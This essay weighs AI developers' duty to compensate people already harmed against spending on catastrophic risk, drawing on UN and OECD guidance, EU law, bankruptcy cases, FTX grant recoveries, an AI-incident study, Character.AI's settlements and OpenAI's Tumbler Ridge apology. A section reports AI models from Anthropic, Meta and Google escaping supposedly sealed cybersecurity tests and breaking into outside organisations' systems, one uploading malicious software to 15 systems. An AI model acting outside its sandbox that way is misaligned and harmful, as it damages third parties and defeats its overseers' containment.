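Under Principle 22, a company that has caused or contributed to a harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in one. This applies even if the company could not have foreseen or prevented the harm, so the principle covers more harms than the repair-first argument, which covers only wrongful injuries. A company linked to the harm only through a business relationship does not have to provide a remedy, though it may choose to.

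The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, applied this scheme to AI in a guide for companies. It came out on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson, in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The OECD illustrates the three kinds of involvement with imaginary companies:

| Involvement | The OECD's example | What the company should do about future harm | Does it owe a remedy for past harm? |
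|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A developer trains a model on users' private data without properly telling them, and the model leaks the data | Stop | Yes |
| Contribution | A developer sells workplace surveillance software without adequate safeguards to a firm with a record of illegal union-busting | Stop contributing, and press the customer to change | Yes, for its contribution |
| Direct link | A developer buys medical images from a contractor whose labellers suffer mental harm from viewing them and get no support | Press the contractor to change | No, but it should press the contractor to provide one |

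The last example matters for the critics' case because many data labellers work for contractors. According to the OECD, a developer that only buys the labelled images owes the workers no remedy. Its link to the harm can become a contribution, however, if it keeps buying and does nothing. This is more lenient than the view of Barry and Øverland, who hold that supplying the means of a harm is enough to bring stricter responsibilities than standing by.

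A developer bears more responsibility for harm if its demands shape how the work is done. One of the UN guide's examples of contributing to harm is a company that changes its orders at the last minute without adjusting deadlines or prices, which pushes its suppliers to break labour standards. A developer would contribute in much the same way if it demanded a million labelled images within days, at a price too low to cover counselling for the labellers.

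Principle 22 also has a gap, because it applies only when a company *identifies* that it has caused or contributed to harm. OpenAI, for example, denies having caused Adam Raine's death. The UN leaves disputed cases to courts and other complaint procedures.

The OECD takes its list of possible remedies from a 2021 paper by B-Tech, a project in which the UN human rights office applies the Guiding Principles to technology companies. The options are restitution, compensation, rehabilitation, satisfaction (such as an apology) and guarantees of non-repetition. The aim is to put the affected people back where they would have been without the harm. In 2023 B-Tech published a list of the human rights risks of generative AI. B-Tech's papers and the OECD's guide are voluntary.

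### Which harm should come first

Under Principle 24, companies that cannot address every harm at once should begin with those that are most severe or that a delay would make impossible to remedy. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects, and how far they can be restored to their earlier position. Money counts as restoration only to the extent that it can return people to that position.

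Principle 24 conflicts with the strict-order reading, on which a developer must finish all repair before it spends anything on catastrophic risk. Under it, a company should deal with a grave future harm before a minor past one. Past harm gets no extra weight for being past, as in the earlier calculations of risk from the $100 million firm's own models.

Past harm can still come first if it is urgent. In the UN guide's example, a company has unfairly dismissed some workers. If the company delays, they may have to move away to find other jobs, and it may never be able to give them their jobs back. A traumatised labeller whose condition will become permanent without treatment has an even stronger case.

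Human extinction would be as severe as possible on all three measures, so a catastrophic risk from a developer's own models seems to take first priority, although the catastrophe may never happen. According to the UN guide, probability can sometimes help a company decide what to do first, but severity should dominate, and low probability alone cannot justify giving a severe harm less priority.

For ordinary businesses this is a sensible rule. A factory owner should not leave the fire exits locked because fires are rare. It works less well for extreme risks. Suppose a developer's model has a 0.1% chance of helping someone make a virus that kills a million people, and a fault in its chatbot will probably contribute to five suicides next year. The virus risk amounts to

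0.1% × 1,000,000 = 1,000 expected deaths

so putting it first seems right. But suppose the chance is only one in a billion. The expected toll is then a thousandth of a death, and it would be absurd to let five people die in order to work on it. Taken literally, the UN guide still keeps the virus first. The word "alone" might offer a way out, since a company could combine low probability with another reason for waiting, such as that it could repair the harm later. But nobody could repair a harm of that kind, so the exception is unavailable exactly where it is most needed.

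The OECD avoids this result by ranking harms on both severity and likelihood. Any reasonable way of combining the two would put the five suicides ahead of the one-in-a-billion virus, though the OECD does not tell companies to multiply them. Most people who fear an AI catastrophe think the chance is much higher than one in a billion, as the 2024 survey of AI researchers suggests. At those higher odds, the UN and OECD rules would usually agree.

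Using likelihood brings back the problem that the company estimates its own risks. In *Prioritisation under Value Chain Due Diligence*, Teixeira de Freitas examines the criteria in such standards and notes that it is difficult to compare how significant different harms are. The OECD asks companies to consult the people affected and explain their ranking publicly, which would at least make it easier to challenge a forecast that suits the company.

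Principle 24 also gives a developer limited room to postpone its victims' claims. It applies only where a company has to choose which harms to address first. The UN guide mentions "legitimate resource and logistical constraints", and a developer that can afford both a safety programme and compensation has no such constraint. The principle sets only the order in which a company addresses harms, so the company remains answerable for all of them.

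Finally, Principle 24 covers only harms that the company may cause, contribute to or be linked to through its business. If a developer funds research on a rival's dangerous model, with which it has no connection, that work is voluntary under the Guiding Principles, and Principle 24 gives no reason to do it before compensating anyone.

### How much of this is binding

The OECD's guide applies the same procedure to present harms and catastrophic risks. Its examples of potentially high-risk uses include help with biological and nuclear weapons, as well as chatbots that offer companionship or mental health advice to children. It gives a chatbot that recommends self-harm as an example of irremediable harm. The OECD also notes that other AI frameworks cover remedies less fully. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* welcomes the general approach but criticises the guide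 for failing to identify many of AI's risks to people and the environment.

*Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) turns similar expectations into law. Companies must look for human rights and environmental harms in their own operations and those of their subsidiaries and business partners, and must remedy harms they have caused alone or jointly. The directive's rules on business partners cover suppliers such as labelling contractors, but mostly do not cover what customers do with a product.

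Two rounds of amendments have delayed and weakened it. An April 2025 directive gave member states an extra year to write the rules into national law, and a February 2026 directive extended the deadline again, to July 2028. Companies must comply from July 2029, according to Eubelius, a Belgian law firm. The 2026 directive also exempted many firms, so that the rules now cover EU companies only if they have more than 5,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion. For companies based elsewhere, including the leading American AI developers, JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* gives a threshold of €1.5 billion in turnover within the EU and no minimum number of employees.

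The most important change for injured people is that the EU dropped its common rules on when victims can sue. They must now rely mainly on national law, though Noerr's *CSDDD amending directive published in the Official Journal of the European Union* notes that a review clause leaves the matter open. Governments can still fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, but a fine does not by itself compensate anyone for their loss.

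### Just before generous

According to an old proverb, people should be just before they are generous. In Sheridan's comedy *The School for Scandal* (1777), the spendthrift Charles Surface is in debt but wants to send £100 to a poor relation. Rowley, his late father's steward, reminds him of the proverb. Charles answers that he would follow it if he could, but that justice is too slow to keep up with generosity.

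The idea is much older. In *On Duties* (44 BC), Cicero denied that the Roman leaders Sulla and Caesar were generous when they took property from its lawful owners and gave it to other people. He argued that nothing is generous unless it is also just. Giving away what one has taken, as in his example, is worse than giving away one's own earnings while owing somebody money.

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas held that someone who has another person's property, whether by theft, loan or deposit, must return it before using it to help anyone else. The holder must return it at once unless the owner agrees to wait. Aquinas made an exception for a need so urgent that it would be lawful to take another person's property to relieve it, provided the owner is not in equal need.

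Aquinas's rule resembles set-aside, which forbids a developer to give anything away until it has reserved the full cost of repair. His exception fits the case of the walker who breaks a farmer's fence to reach a drowning child. The exception would let a developer use money it owes its victims to stop an imminent catastrophe, but perhaps not if one of those victims would die without treatment.

Aquinas also held that if the owner is still unknown after a careful search, the person who has the property should give its value to charity for the good of the owner's soul. A developer that had caused about four of 14 deaths, without being able to tell which four, could not use this rule to justify funding suicide prevention instead of paying the families. It knows the 14 families and could divide the money among them.

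### How creditors recover gifts

English law has let creditors undo some transfers since a statute of 1571. In the United States, a bankruptcy trustee can recover a gift made in the two years before the bankruptcy if the debtor was already insolvent or the gift made it insolvent. State laws often cover gifts made up to four years earlier. A recipient has a defence if it acted honestly and gave fair value in return, but a charity usually gives donors nothing that their creditors could use.

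Suppose a company owes $100 million and has $70 million. It gives $10 million to a charity and then goes bankrupt. With $60 million left, it can pay its creditors 60 cents for each dollar it owes them. If the trustee recovers the gift, they get 70 cents. If the company had started with $200 million, it could have made the same gift and still paid everyone in full, so the law would normally leave the gift alone. In general, a debtor with assets *A* and debts *D* can safely give away *G* only if

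*A* − *G* ≥ *D*

This is close to the set-aside rule, except that the law only requires a company to keep enough to pay, not to hold the money in a separate fund.

Claims that no court has decided also count as debts, even while the developer is contesting them. A federal appeals court explained in 1988 that, to work out whether a company is solvent, one should multiply a possible debt by the chance that it will fall due. A developer facing $1 billion in claims, with a 30% chance of losing them all, would therefore count $300 million as debt.

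Debt law does sometimes let charities keep a debtor's gifts. After bankruptcy trustees had recovered donations from churches, Congress passed a law in 1998 protecting many of individuals' gifts to charities, including most gifts of up to 15% of a person's yearly income. The law does not protect gifts by companies.

### The FTX grants

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX tested these rules on money meant to prevent catastrophes. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, unable to return billions of dollars to its customers, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

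FTX executives had launched a Future Fund that earmarked $30 million for AI safety, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*. In a lawsuit, the managers of the bankrupt estate alleged that the FTX Foundation had received grants straight from bank accounts containing customers' money, and that it did little except "enhance the public stature" of the executives (Fortune (2023) reported the suit). The estate then set about recovering donations:

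| Recipient | Sum | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford University | About $5.5 million | Largely pandemic prevention and research | Stanford said in September 2023 that it would return everything |
| Center for AI Safety | $6.5 million | AI safety | In October 2023 the estate was examining whether it could recover the money |
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25 million | AI safety research | The centre said it would set the money aside for customers and creditors |
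| Effective Ventures | About $26.8 million | Effective altruist projects, some on catastrophic risk | The charity agreed in December 2023 to pay back all it had received in 2022 |

Fortune (2023) reported the Stanford figure from the estate's court papers, and Nover's *Hard Numbers* gives the sum for the Center for AI Safety. By May 2024, the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing them, according to an examiner's findings quoted in the online post *FTX examiner report*. The time limit for new claims has since passed, at least in the United States, according to the title of another post, *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*.

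The Alignment Research Center believed that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whether or not the law required it to pay. The charity was working on catastrophic risk and could have argued that its research would protect those customers along with everyone else, but it put their claim first.

The $70 million in recovered gifts made little difference to the customers, because it was only about 0.5% of the $14.7 billion or more that the estate expected to distribute. The estate eventually had enough to pay most customers more than their accounts had been worth on the day of the bankruptcy, though many would have had even more if they had kept their coins, which had risen in price.

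Some of the money came from FTX's $500 million investment in the AI developer Anthropic. The estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. If FTX had funded the same research with a grant, its creditors would have had no shares to sell, only a claim against the recipient.

### Why a solvent developer is different

FTX could not repay its customers when it collapsed, whereas the leading AI developers can usually raise money by borrowing or selling shares. As long as a developer can pay everyone it has injured, debt law does not stop it from giving to charity. Its victims may have to sue to get their money, but they have no claim on the charities. However, investors can lose confidence quickly. They valued FTX at $32 billion in January 2022, ten months before it went bankrupt.

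FTX's customers had also handed over money for safekeeping, so the estate could argue that FTX had given away the customers' money. A user injured by a chatbot is owed money but never owned the developer's revenue, so Cicero's and Aquinas's examples fit FTX's customers better than they fit that user.

Bankruptcy law does not favour injured people over all other creditors either. Suppose a developer fails with $10 billion in assets. It owes $8 billion to lenders whose loans are secured by its data centres, $4 billion to people it injured and $4 billion to suppliers. If the data centres are worth at least $8 billion, the lenders get all their money. The injured people and the suppliers share the remaining $2 billion, or 25 cents for each dollar they are owed. Repair therefore ranks below secured loans, level with unpaid supplier bills and above gifts.

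The most important difference is that a developer gets something in return when it spends money on the safety of its own systems, so the spending is not a gift. If it pays a fair price for security guards or outside testers, creditors generally cannot recover the money. The law may even put such spending ahead of old debts. In 1986 the US Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy trustee could not abandon a site that was leaking toxic oil if doing so would break laws protecting the public from such dangers. In 2019 the Supreme Court of Canada required the estate of a bankrupt oil company, Redwater Energy, to deal with its disused wells before paying its creditors.

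By the same reasoning, a bankrupt developer with a dangerous model might have to keep paying to guard it against theft before repaying its creditors. This fits Keating's view that avoiding injury takes priority over repairing it. The Canadian case is an imperfect test of that view, though, because the main creditor was a bank, not someone the company had hurt.

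## What developers have done for people already harmed

Under human rights standards, companies should remedy the harm they cause, but those standards are mostly voluntary. *What Comes After Harm?* examined what followed 1,060 AI incidents and found that the people affected received compensation in only 65.

### What followed 1,060 AI incidents

The incidents come from the AIAAIC repository, a volunteer-run public database of AI failures and controversies. The researchers used every complete entry submitted before December 2024. The companies range from Google and Tesla to an airline and a food delivery firm, so the results describe businesses that make or use AI, not just the largest developers.

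Three researchers read all the summaries and found 671 incidents that something tangible had followed, such as a refund, a redesign or an investigation with consequences. They compiled a list of ten kinds of response from a random sample of 200 of these. They then checked 20 more incidents and found no new kinds.

To count the responses, they had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, read the summary of each of the 1,060 incidents and the news articles linked to it. They grouped the ten kinds of response under four goals:

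| Goal | Responses that count towards it | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | Public outcry; statements by whoever was responsible | 54% |
| Attribution | Investigations; lawsuits | 47% |
| Remedy | Fines, criminal charges and dismissals; compensation | 15% |
| Reform | Design changes; removed content and recalls; discontinued products; new laws and policies | 28% |

(One incident can count towards several goals, so the shares add up to more than 100%.)

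The researchers conclude that most responses stop at the early, largely symbolic steps. Even the 54% figure overstates how often companies admit to harm, because it includes denials. After a crash involving its automated driving system, for example, Tesla released vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was at fault.

The 15% for remedy similarly overstates repair, because it combines compensation with punishment. Authorities and employers imposed penalties in 114 incidents, but a fine normally goes to the government. The largest sum in the paper is a $5 billion fine on Facebook over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. The paper's examples of compensation are far smaller. A background-check company provided $10.5 million in relief to people affected by its inaccurate reports. DoorDash paid $2.5 million to end a class action over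 misleading tipping practices, and a court in Milan ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 for autocomplete suggestions that damaged the entrepreneur's reputation.

Compensation, the response most relevant to the duty of repair, was provided in 65 of 1,060 incidents (6.13%). AI companies provided it in 53 of those. They changed a system's design in 109 incidents, about twice as many, and issued public statements in 489. Companies seem readier to fix a product than to compensate the people it hurt. The researchers argue that systemic changes cannot replace direct redress, a claim close to the fourth premise of the repair-first argument.

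The 94% of incidents without a payment are not all unpaid debts. Some are controversies with no obvious claimant, such as criticism of a start-up called Moodbeam for monitoring workers' emotions. In others the wrongdoer was a user, such as a Massachusetts man whom police arrested for cyberstalking a victim with AI-generated fake nude images. If only 400 of the incidents left someone with a valid claim against a company, the 65 payments would cover at most 16% of them. Companies could have paid in half of the cases where they owed something only if there were no more than 130 such cases, or about one incident in eight.

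The figure is also lower because lawsuits take years, and the researchers noted that few in their sample had been resolved. One of their examples is Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI, which she filed in October 2024 and settled in 2026, too late to be counted.

The database relies mainly on news reports, so it can miss both confidential payments and injuries that no journalist wrote about, such as the trauma of a data labeller who never complained in public. These two gaps bias the figure in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

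GPT-4 Turbo made mistakes too. When the researchers compared its answers with their own on 200 incidents, it was right 87% of the time about what had happened and 79% of the time about who had done it. Suppose it missed a quarter of the real payments and invented none. The true share would then be

6.13% / 0.75 ≈ 8.2%

If instead a quarter of the payments it reported were mistakes and it missed none, the true share would be about 4.6%. Compensation is uncommon under either assumption.

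The people affected rarely had much say in the outcome, and almost no case contained evidence that anyone had consulted them about the response. Their main formal option was to sue, which users did in 84 incidents and people who had not used the system did in 27. Cases brought by regulators were far more likely to have concrete consequences, so a company may be punished while the injured person receives nothing.

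### The Character.AI settlements

Garcia alleged that Character.AI's companion chatbot had caused the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell. In January 2026 she agreed in principle to settle with the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The same defendants settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reported that families in Colorado, New York and Texas were among those settling, and that the court documents did not disclose the terms.

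*ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court dockets on an app maker's website, gives the details of what followed. The New York plaintiff's notice of dismissal describes a "global settlement" with "numerous claimants". A California probate court approved it in July, and a referee approved the individual settlements on 11 October. Garcia dismissed her suit four days later, and the Texas case ended on 21 October, both "with prejudice", so the plaintiffs cannot bring the same claims again. The terms are still not on the docket, so outsiders cannot tell how much the families received, or whether the money came from Character.AI or Google.

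The settlements are the clearest sign so far that families can obtain something from companies they blame for a chatbot's harm. They are weaker evidence that the companies have repaired it, because the amount a family will accept depends on its chance of winning in court. Suppose a family has lost $5 million, has a 40% chance of winning at trial and would have to spend $500,000 on the case. It can expect

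40% × $5 million − $500,000 = $1.5 million

An offer of $1.8 million is then better than a trial. But if the company did wrongfully cause the death, that amount covers only 36% of the family's loss.

The family's agreement ends the legal claim, but it is less clear whether it ends the moral one. In the earlier example, a family gave up $400,000 because it wanted the developer to build a safeguard for teenagers. This family gives up $3.2 million because it might lose in court, and perhaps because it cannot face years of litigation. A developer that knows from its own records that it was at fault would have reason to offer more than the family could expect from a trial.

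Google's part in the settlement matters because Google can afford to pay. Google had told the court that it neither made nor distributed the app, and that investing in a company and providing services to it did not make Google responsible for what the company did. But Google had close ties to Character.AI and had rehired both of its founders. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports a $2.7 billion deal between the two companies. By settling, Google avoided a ruling on whether those ties made it liable.

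In late November 2025, with several suits pending, Character.AI also banned users under 18 from its main open-ended chat feature, according to K-12 Dive. It had promised an age check to enforce the ban and said it would launch and fund an AI safety lab.

The ban is much closer to repair than the lab. When the judge in Garcia's case allowed the claim that the app was defective, she pointed to its alleged lack of age verification, so the ban and the age check address a fault that Garcia had identified. They could serve as a guarantee that the same harm will not happen to another child. A safety lab may do good work, but bereaved families have no special interest in it unless they asked for it.

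### A developer that cannot pay everyone

On 12 October 2026, the day after the referee approved the individual settlements, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Legal costs were only part of the trouble, so the bankruptcy is weak evidence that paying for past harm can destroy a developer. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports the company's view that its business would have been unsustainable even without those costs.

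The company's accounts support that view. *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Koebler's figures from the chief executive's declaration, reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026. That is about $7 million a month, and its total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so it would have lost money even without paying lawyers or staff. By August it was losing $8–9 million a month, even after cutting jobs and switching to cheaper hardware.

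Character.AI owes more than $50 million, and Disney has made a baseline bid of $20 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The bid is for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property. On 4 November the court approved rules for an auction, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), so the final sum may be higher. If Disney's $20 million were the only money available and all creditors ranked equally, they would receive less than 40 cents per dollar owed, before deducting the costs of the bankruptcy.

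The families who settled may be in a better position than other creditors. If Google or an insurer paid them, the bankruptcy probably does not threaten their money. If Character.AI itself paid them shortly before filing, the estate might be able to recover the money, because American bankruptcy law allows it to reclaim some payments that an insolvent debtor made to creditors in the 90 days before filing. A child harmed by the chatbot whose family had not settled would have to claim alongside the other unsecured creditors.

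If Character.AI gave the promised safety lab money while insolvent, creditors might also be able to recover the gift, as the FTX estate recovered donations to charities.

The sale also creates a conflict between past and future victims. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny. Such conditions protect future users, but a buyer may pay less for a business that must comply with them. Suppose the company owes $50 million, and the conditions reduce the best offer from $25 million to $20 million. Creditors then recover 40 cents on the dollar instead of 50, and anyone with an unpaid injury claim bears part of that loss.

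The states are still right to insist on safeguards. On Keating's view, avoiding injury takes priority over repairing it, and the creditors have no right to a higher price that a buyer could pay only by endangering children. But the injured people among them can fairly complain that they are paying for safeguards Character.AI should have had from the beginning.

### OpenAI's apology to Tumbler Ridge

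Sam Altman's letter to Tumbler Ridge became public on 24 April 2026, more than two months after the shooting. According to the text in Tumbler RidgeLines (2026), he had spoken with the town's mayor and British Columbia's premier, David Eby. They had agreed that a public apology was necessary but that people needed time to grieve first. Fortune (2026) reports that he also repeated a commitment to work with both men on preventing similar attacks.

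An apology is a recognised form of remedy, and on Fornaroli's theory it is the model for all the others. The Next Web (2026) noted that OpenAI's letter contained no specific policy commitments and did not say what the company would change. The letter also did not mention that staff had wanted to report the shooter and that the company had decided against it. Eby agreed that an apology was needed but thought this one "grossly insufficient" for what the families had suffered.

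If an apology is meant to show victims that the wrongdoer takes them seriously, it should name the decision that failed them. Altman regretted that OpenAI had not alerted the police, which could describe an oversight, but he did not acknowledge that the company's leaders had rejected a warning from their own staff. The people of Tumbler Ridge would probably want the company to answer for that choice.

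The letter's promise was also about the future. Altman wrote that OpenAI would work with governments to prevent anything like this from happening again. A specific commitment to do this could be part of repair, since survivors have a strong interest in preventing another shooting, but it would not pay for the treatment of the 27 people who were wounded.

Fear of lawsuits is a poor reason to delay such help, because under the federal rules of evidence an offer to pay someone's medical expenses can't be used to prove liability for the injury. In September, 30 people who were present at the shooting, including students, teachers and a principal, sued in a US federal court, where that rule applies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

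### Safety tests that harmed outsiders

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic checked more than 141,000 runs of its own tests. It found three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems during tests that it should have sealed off from the internet, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). The earliest dated from April. In one incident, a model uploaded malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems before it was removed, according to *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (Horne, 2026).

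By its own account, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of a problem. It had identified all three incidents by 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. Two said they had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third at the end of July. Defense One (2026) reports that Anthropic was working with the affected companies and reviewing its tests with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Irregular, the security firm that had helped run them.

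Telling victims that they have been harmed is an important part of repair in cases like these. A family whose child has died knows of its loss, even if the cause is in dispute, but an organisation that does not know about a break-in cannot look for damage, warn its customers or ask for compensation. Only Anthropic and its partner had the records that showed what had happened, so repair could not begin until one of them looked. Barry's principle that people should act when they suspect they have caused harm therefore had to be combined with a duty to investigate, and Anthropic's review is a good example of what that duty involves.

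Anthropic was also fairly open about fault. It wrote that several measures, by both it and its partner, "could have prevented these incidents or at least reduced their likelihood". This suggests the intrusions were avoidable harm rather than bad luck, so the second premise applies to them. Anthropic probably found this easier to admit than fault for a death, since the damage seems to have been modest and nobody was suing.

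Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* quotes another sentence from the company: "We are approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were ours alone". This resembles joint and several liability, but it refers to fixes, which prevent future incidents. Full repair would also reimburse the victims for what they spent. If checking and cleaning each of the 15 systems cost $20,000, for example, the total would be $300,000, a small sum for a large developer.

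CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report similar intrusions by models from two other developers, Meta and Google.

In these cases, work meant to prevent future harm caused the harm that needs repair, which complicates the picture of a developer choosing between the two duties. The tests were meant to show how dangerous a model's hacking abilities were before the public could use it, which is part of a developer's duty not to harm, but that purpose does not excuse the damage. A factory owner who floods the shop next door while testing sprinklers was right to test them, but still owes the shopkeeper for the ruined stock, even if the sprinklers also protect the shop from fire.

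The search for the third organisation is a real case of the problem in the earlier example, where a claimant did not answer the firm's letters. On the strict-order reading, Anthropic could not have spent anything on catastrophic risk, including tests of whether its next model could help someone attack a hospital, until it had found that organisation and repaired any damage. It was sensible to stop the tests until Anthropic could contain them, since they might have hurt someone else, but keeping them stopped until every victim had replied would have protected nobody.

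### Whether repair and safety work compete for money

Judging by Character.AI's accounts, a developer need not take money for victims out of its safety budget, though critics and developers often argue as if it must. In the first eight months of 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing to run its chatbot, far more than the $19.7 million it spent on salaries and benefits. If it lacked the money to compensate the families, it could have offered the chatbot to fewer people before cutting safety measures.

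The lawsuits may even have increased spending on both repair and prevention. Character.AI banned minors from open-ended chat while families were suing it, then settled with them. This does not prove that the suits caused the ban, especially since regulators were also pressing for age checks, but it fits the theory that people who expect to pay for harm take more care to avoid it. If the theory is right, paying victims and preventing injuries to users tend to go together. Preventing a catastrophe may be different, because a developer could not pay for the damage.

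Large developers have more options than Character.AI had. Bot Mutiny cites Koebler's point that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google face many of the same costs, but OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly raised new cash, and Meta and Google can subsidise AI with advertising revenue. Like the firm with $120 million in the earlier example, such a company can pay for repair without cutting its safety work.

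In March 2026 Fortune (2026) put a donation by the OpenAI Foundation at $1 billion. That is about 95 times the $10.5 million that the background-check company paid, the largest payment to injured people among the examples in *What Comes After Harm?*. The comparison is rough, because the foundation had nothing to do with that company's mistakes and the sums in the Character.AI settlements are unknown. The donation also doesn't measure spending on catastrophic risk, since the foundation's programmes include work on curing diseases.

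How much OpenAI might owe is also uncertain, but payouts in other industries suggest a range. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) says that similar suits over social media have produced verdicts of $375 million, and that American states' suits against tobacco companies in the 1990s led to settlements costing hundreds of billions. A bill of $375 million would be three-eighths of the foundation's donation, and OpenAI could probably pay it by raising money, without giving up any safety research. A bill as large as the tobacco settlements could exceed the foundation's entire assets of roughly $130 billion, and repair would then compete for money with everything else the company does.

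Even the smaller bill would cost the foundation something, because it owns about 26% of the company. If a payment lowered the company's value by the same amount, $375 million for victims would reduce the value of the foundation's stake by

26% × $375 million ≈ $98 million

Paying injured people might leave the foundation with less to give to medical research and work on AI risk. That would be a real loss, but it is hardly a reason not to pay. If the company owes the money, the foundation's stake was always worth less than it appeared, and without the payment the foundation would be giving away wealth that depended on leaving injured people unpaid.

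Fortune also quotes Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, who said that people judging the foundation's control of OpenAI tend to focus on whether the wealth it creates goes to charity, but that whether the product itself serves humanity is equally important. A large donation can put that wealth toward charity, but grants to other people can't change what the product has done to its users, which partly determines whether it serves humanity.

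Staff time can be scarcer than money. When Anthropic discovered the intrusions, it stopped its cybersecurity tests and had people review transcripts and contact the affected organisations. Those people could not do other safety work at the same time, and a company cannot quickly hire experienced replacements. For a short period, helping past victims can therefore delay work that protects future ones. A developer can reduce this conflict by preparing for it, for example by keeping separate staff to handle incidents and claims, so that injured people do not have to wait for the safety team.
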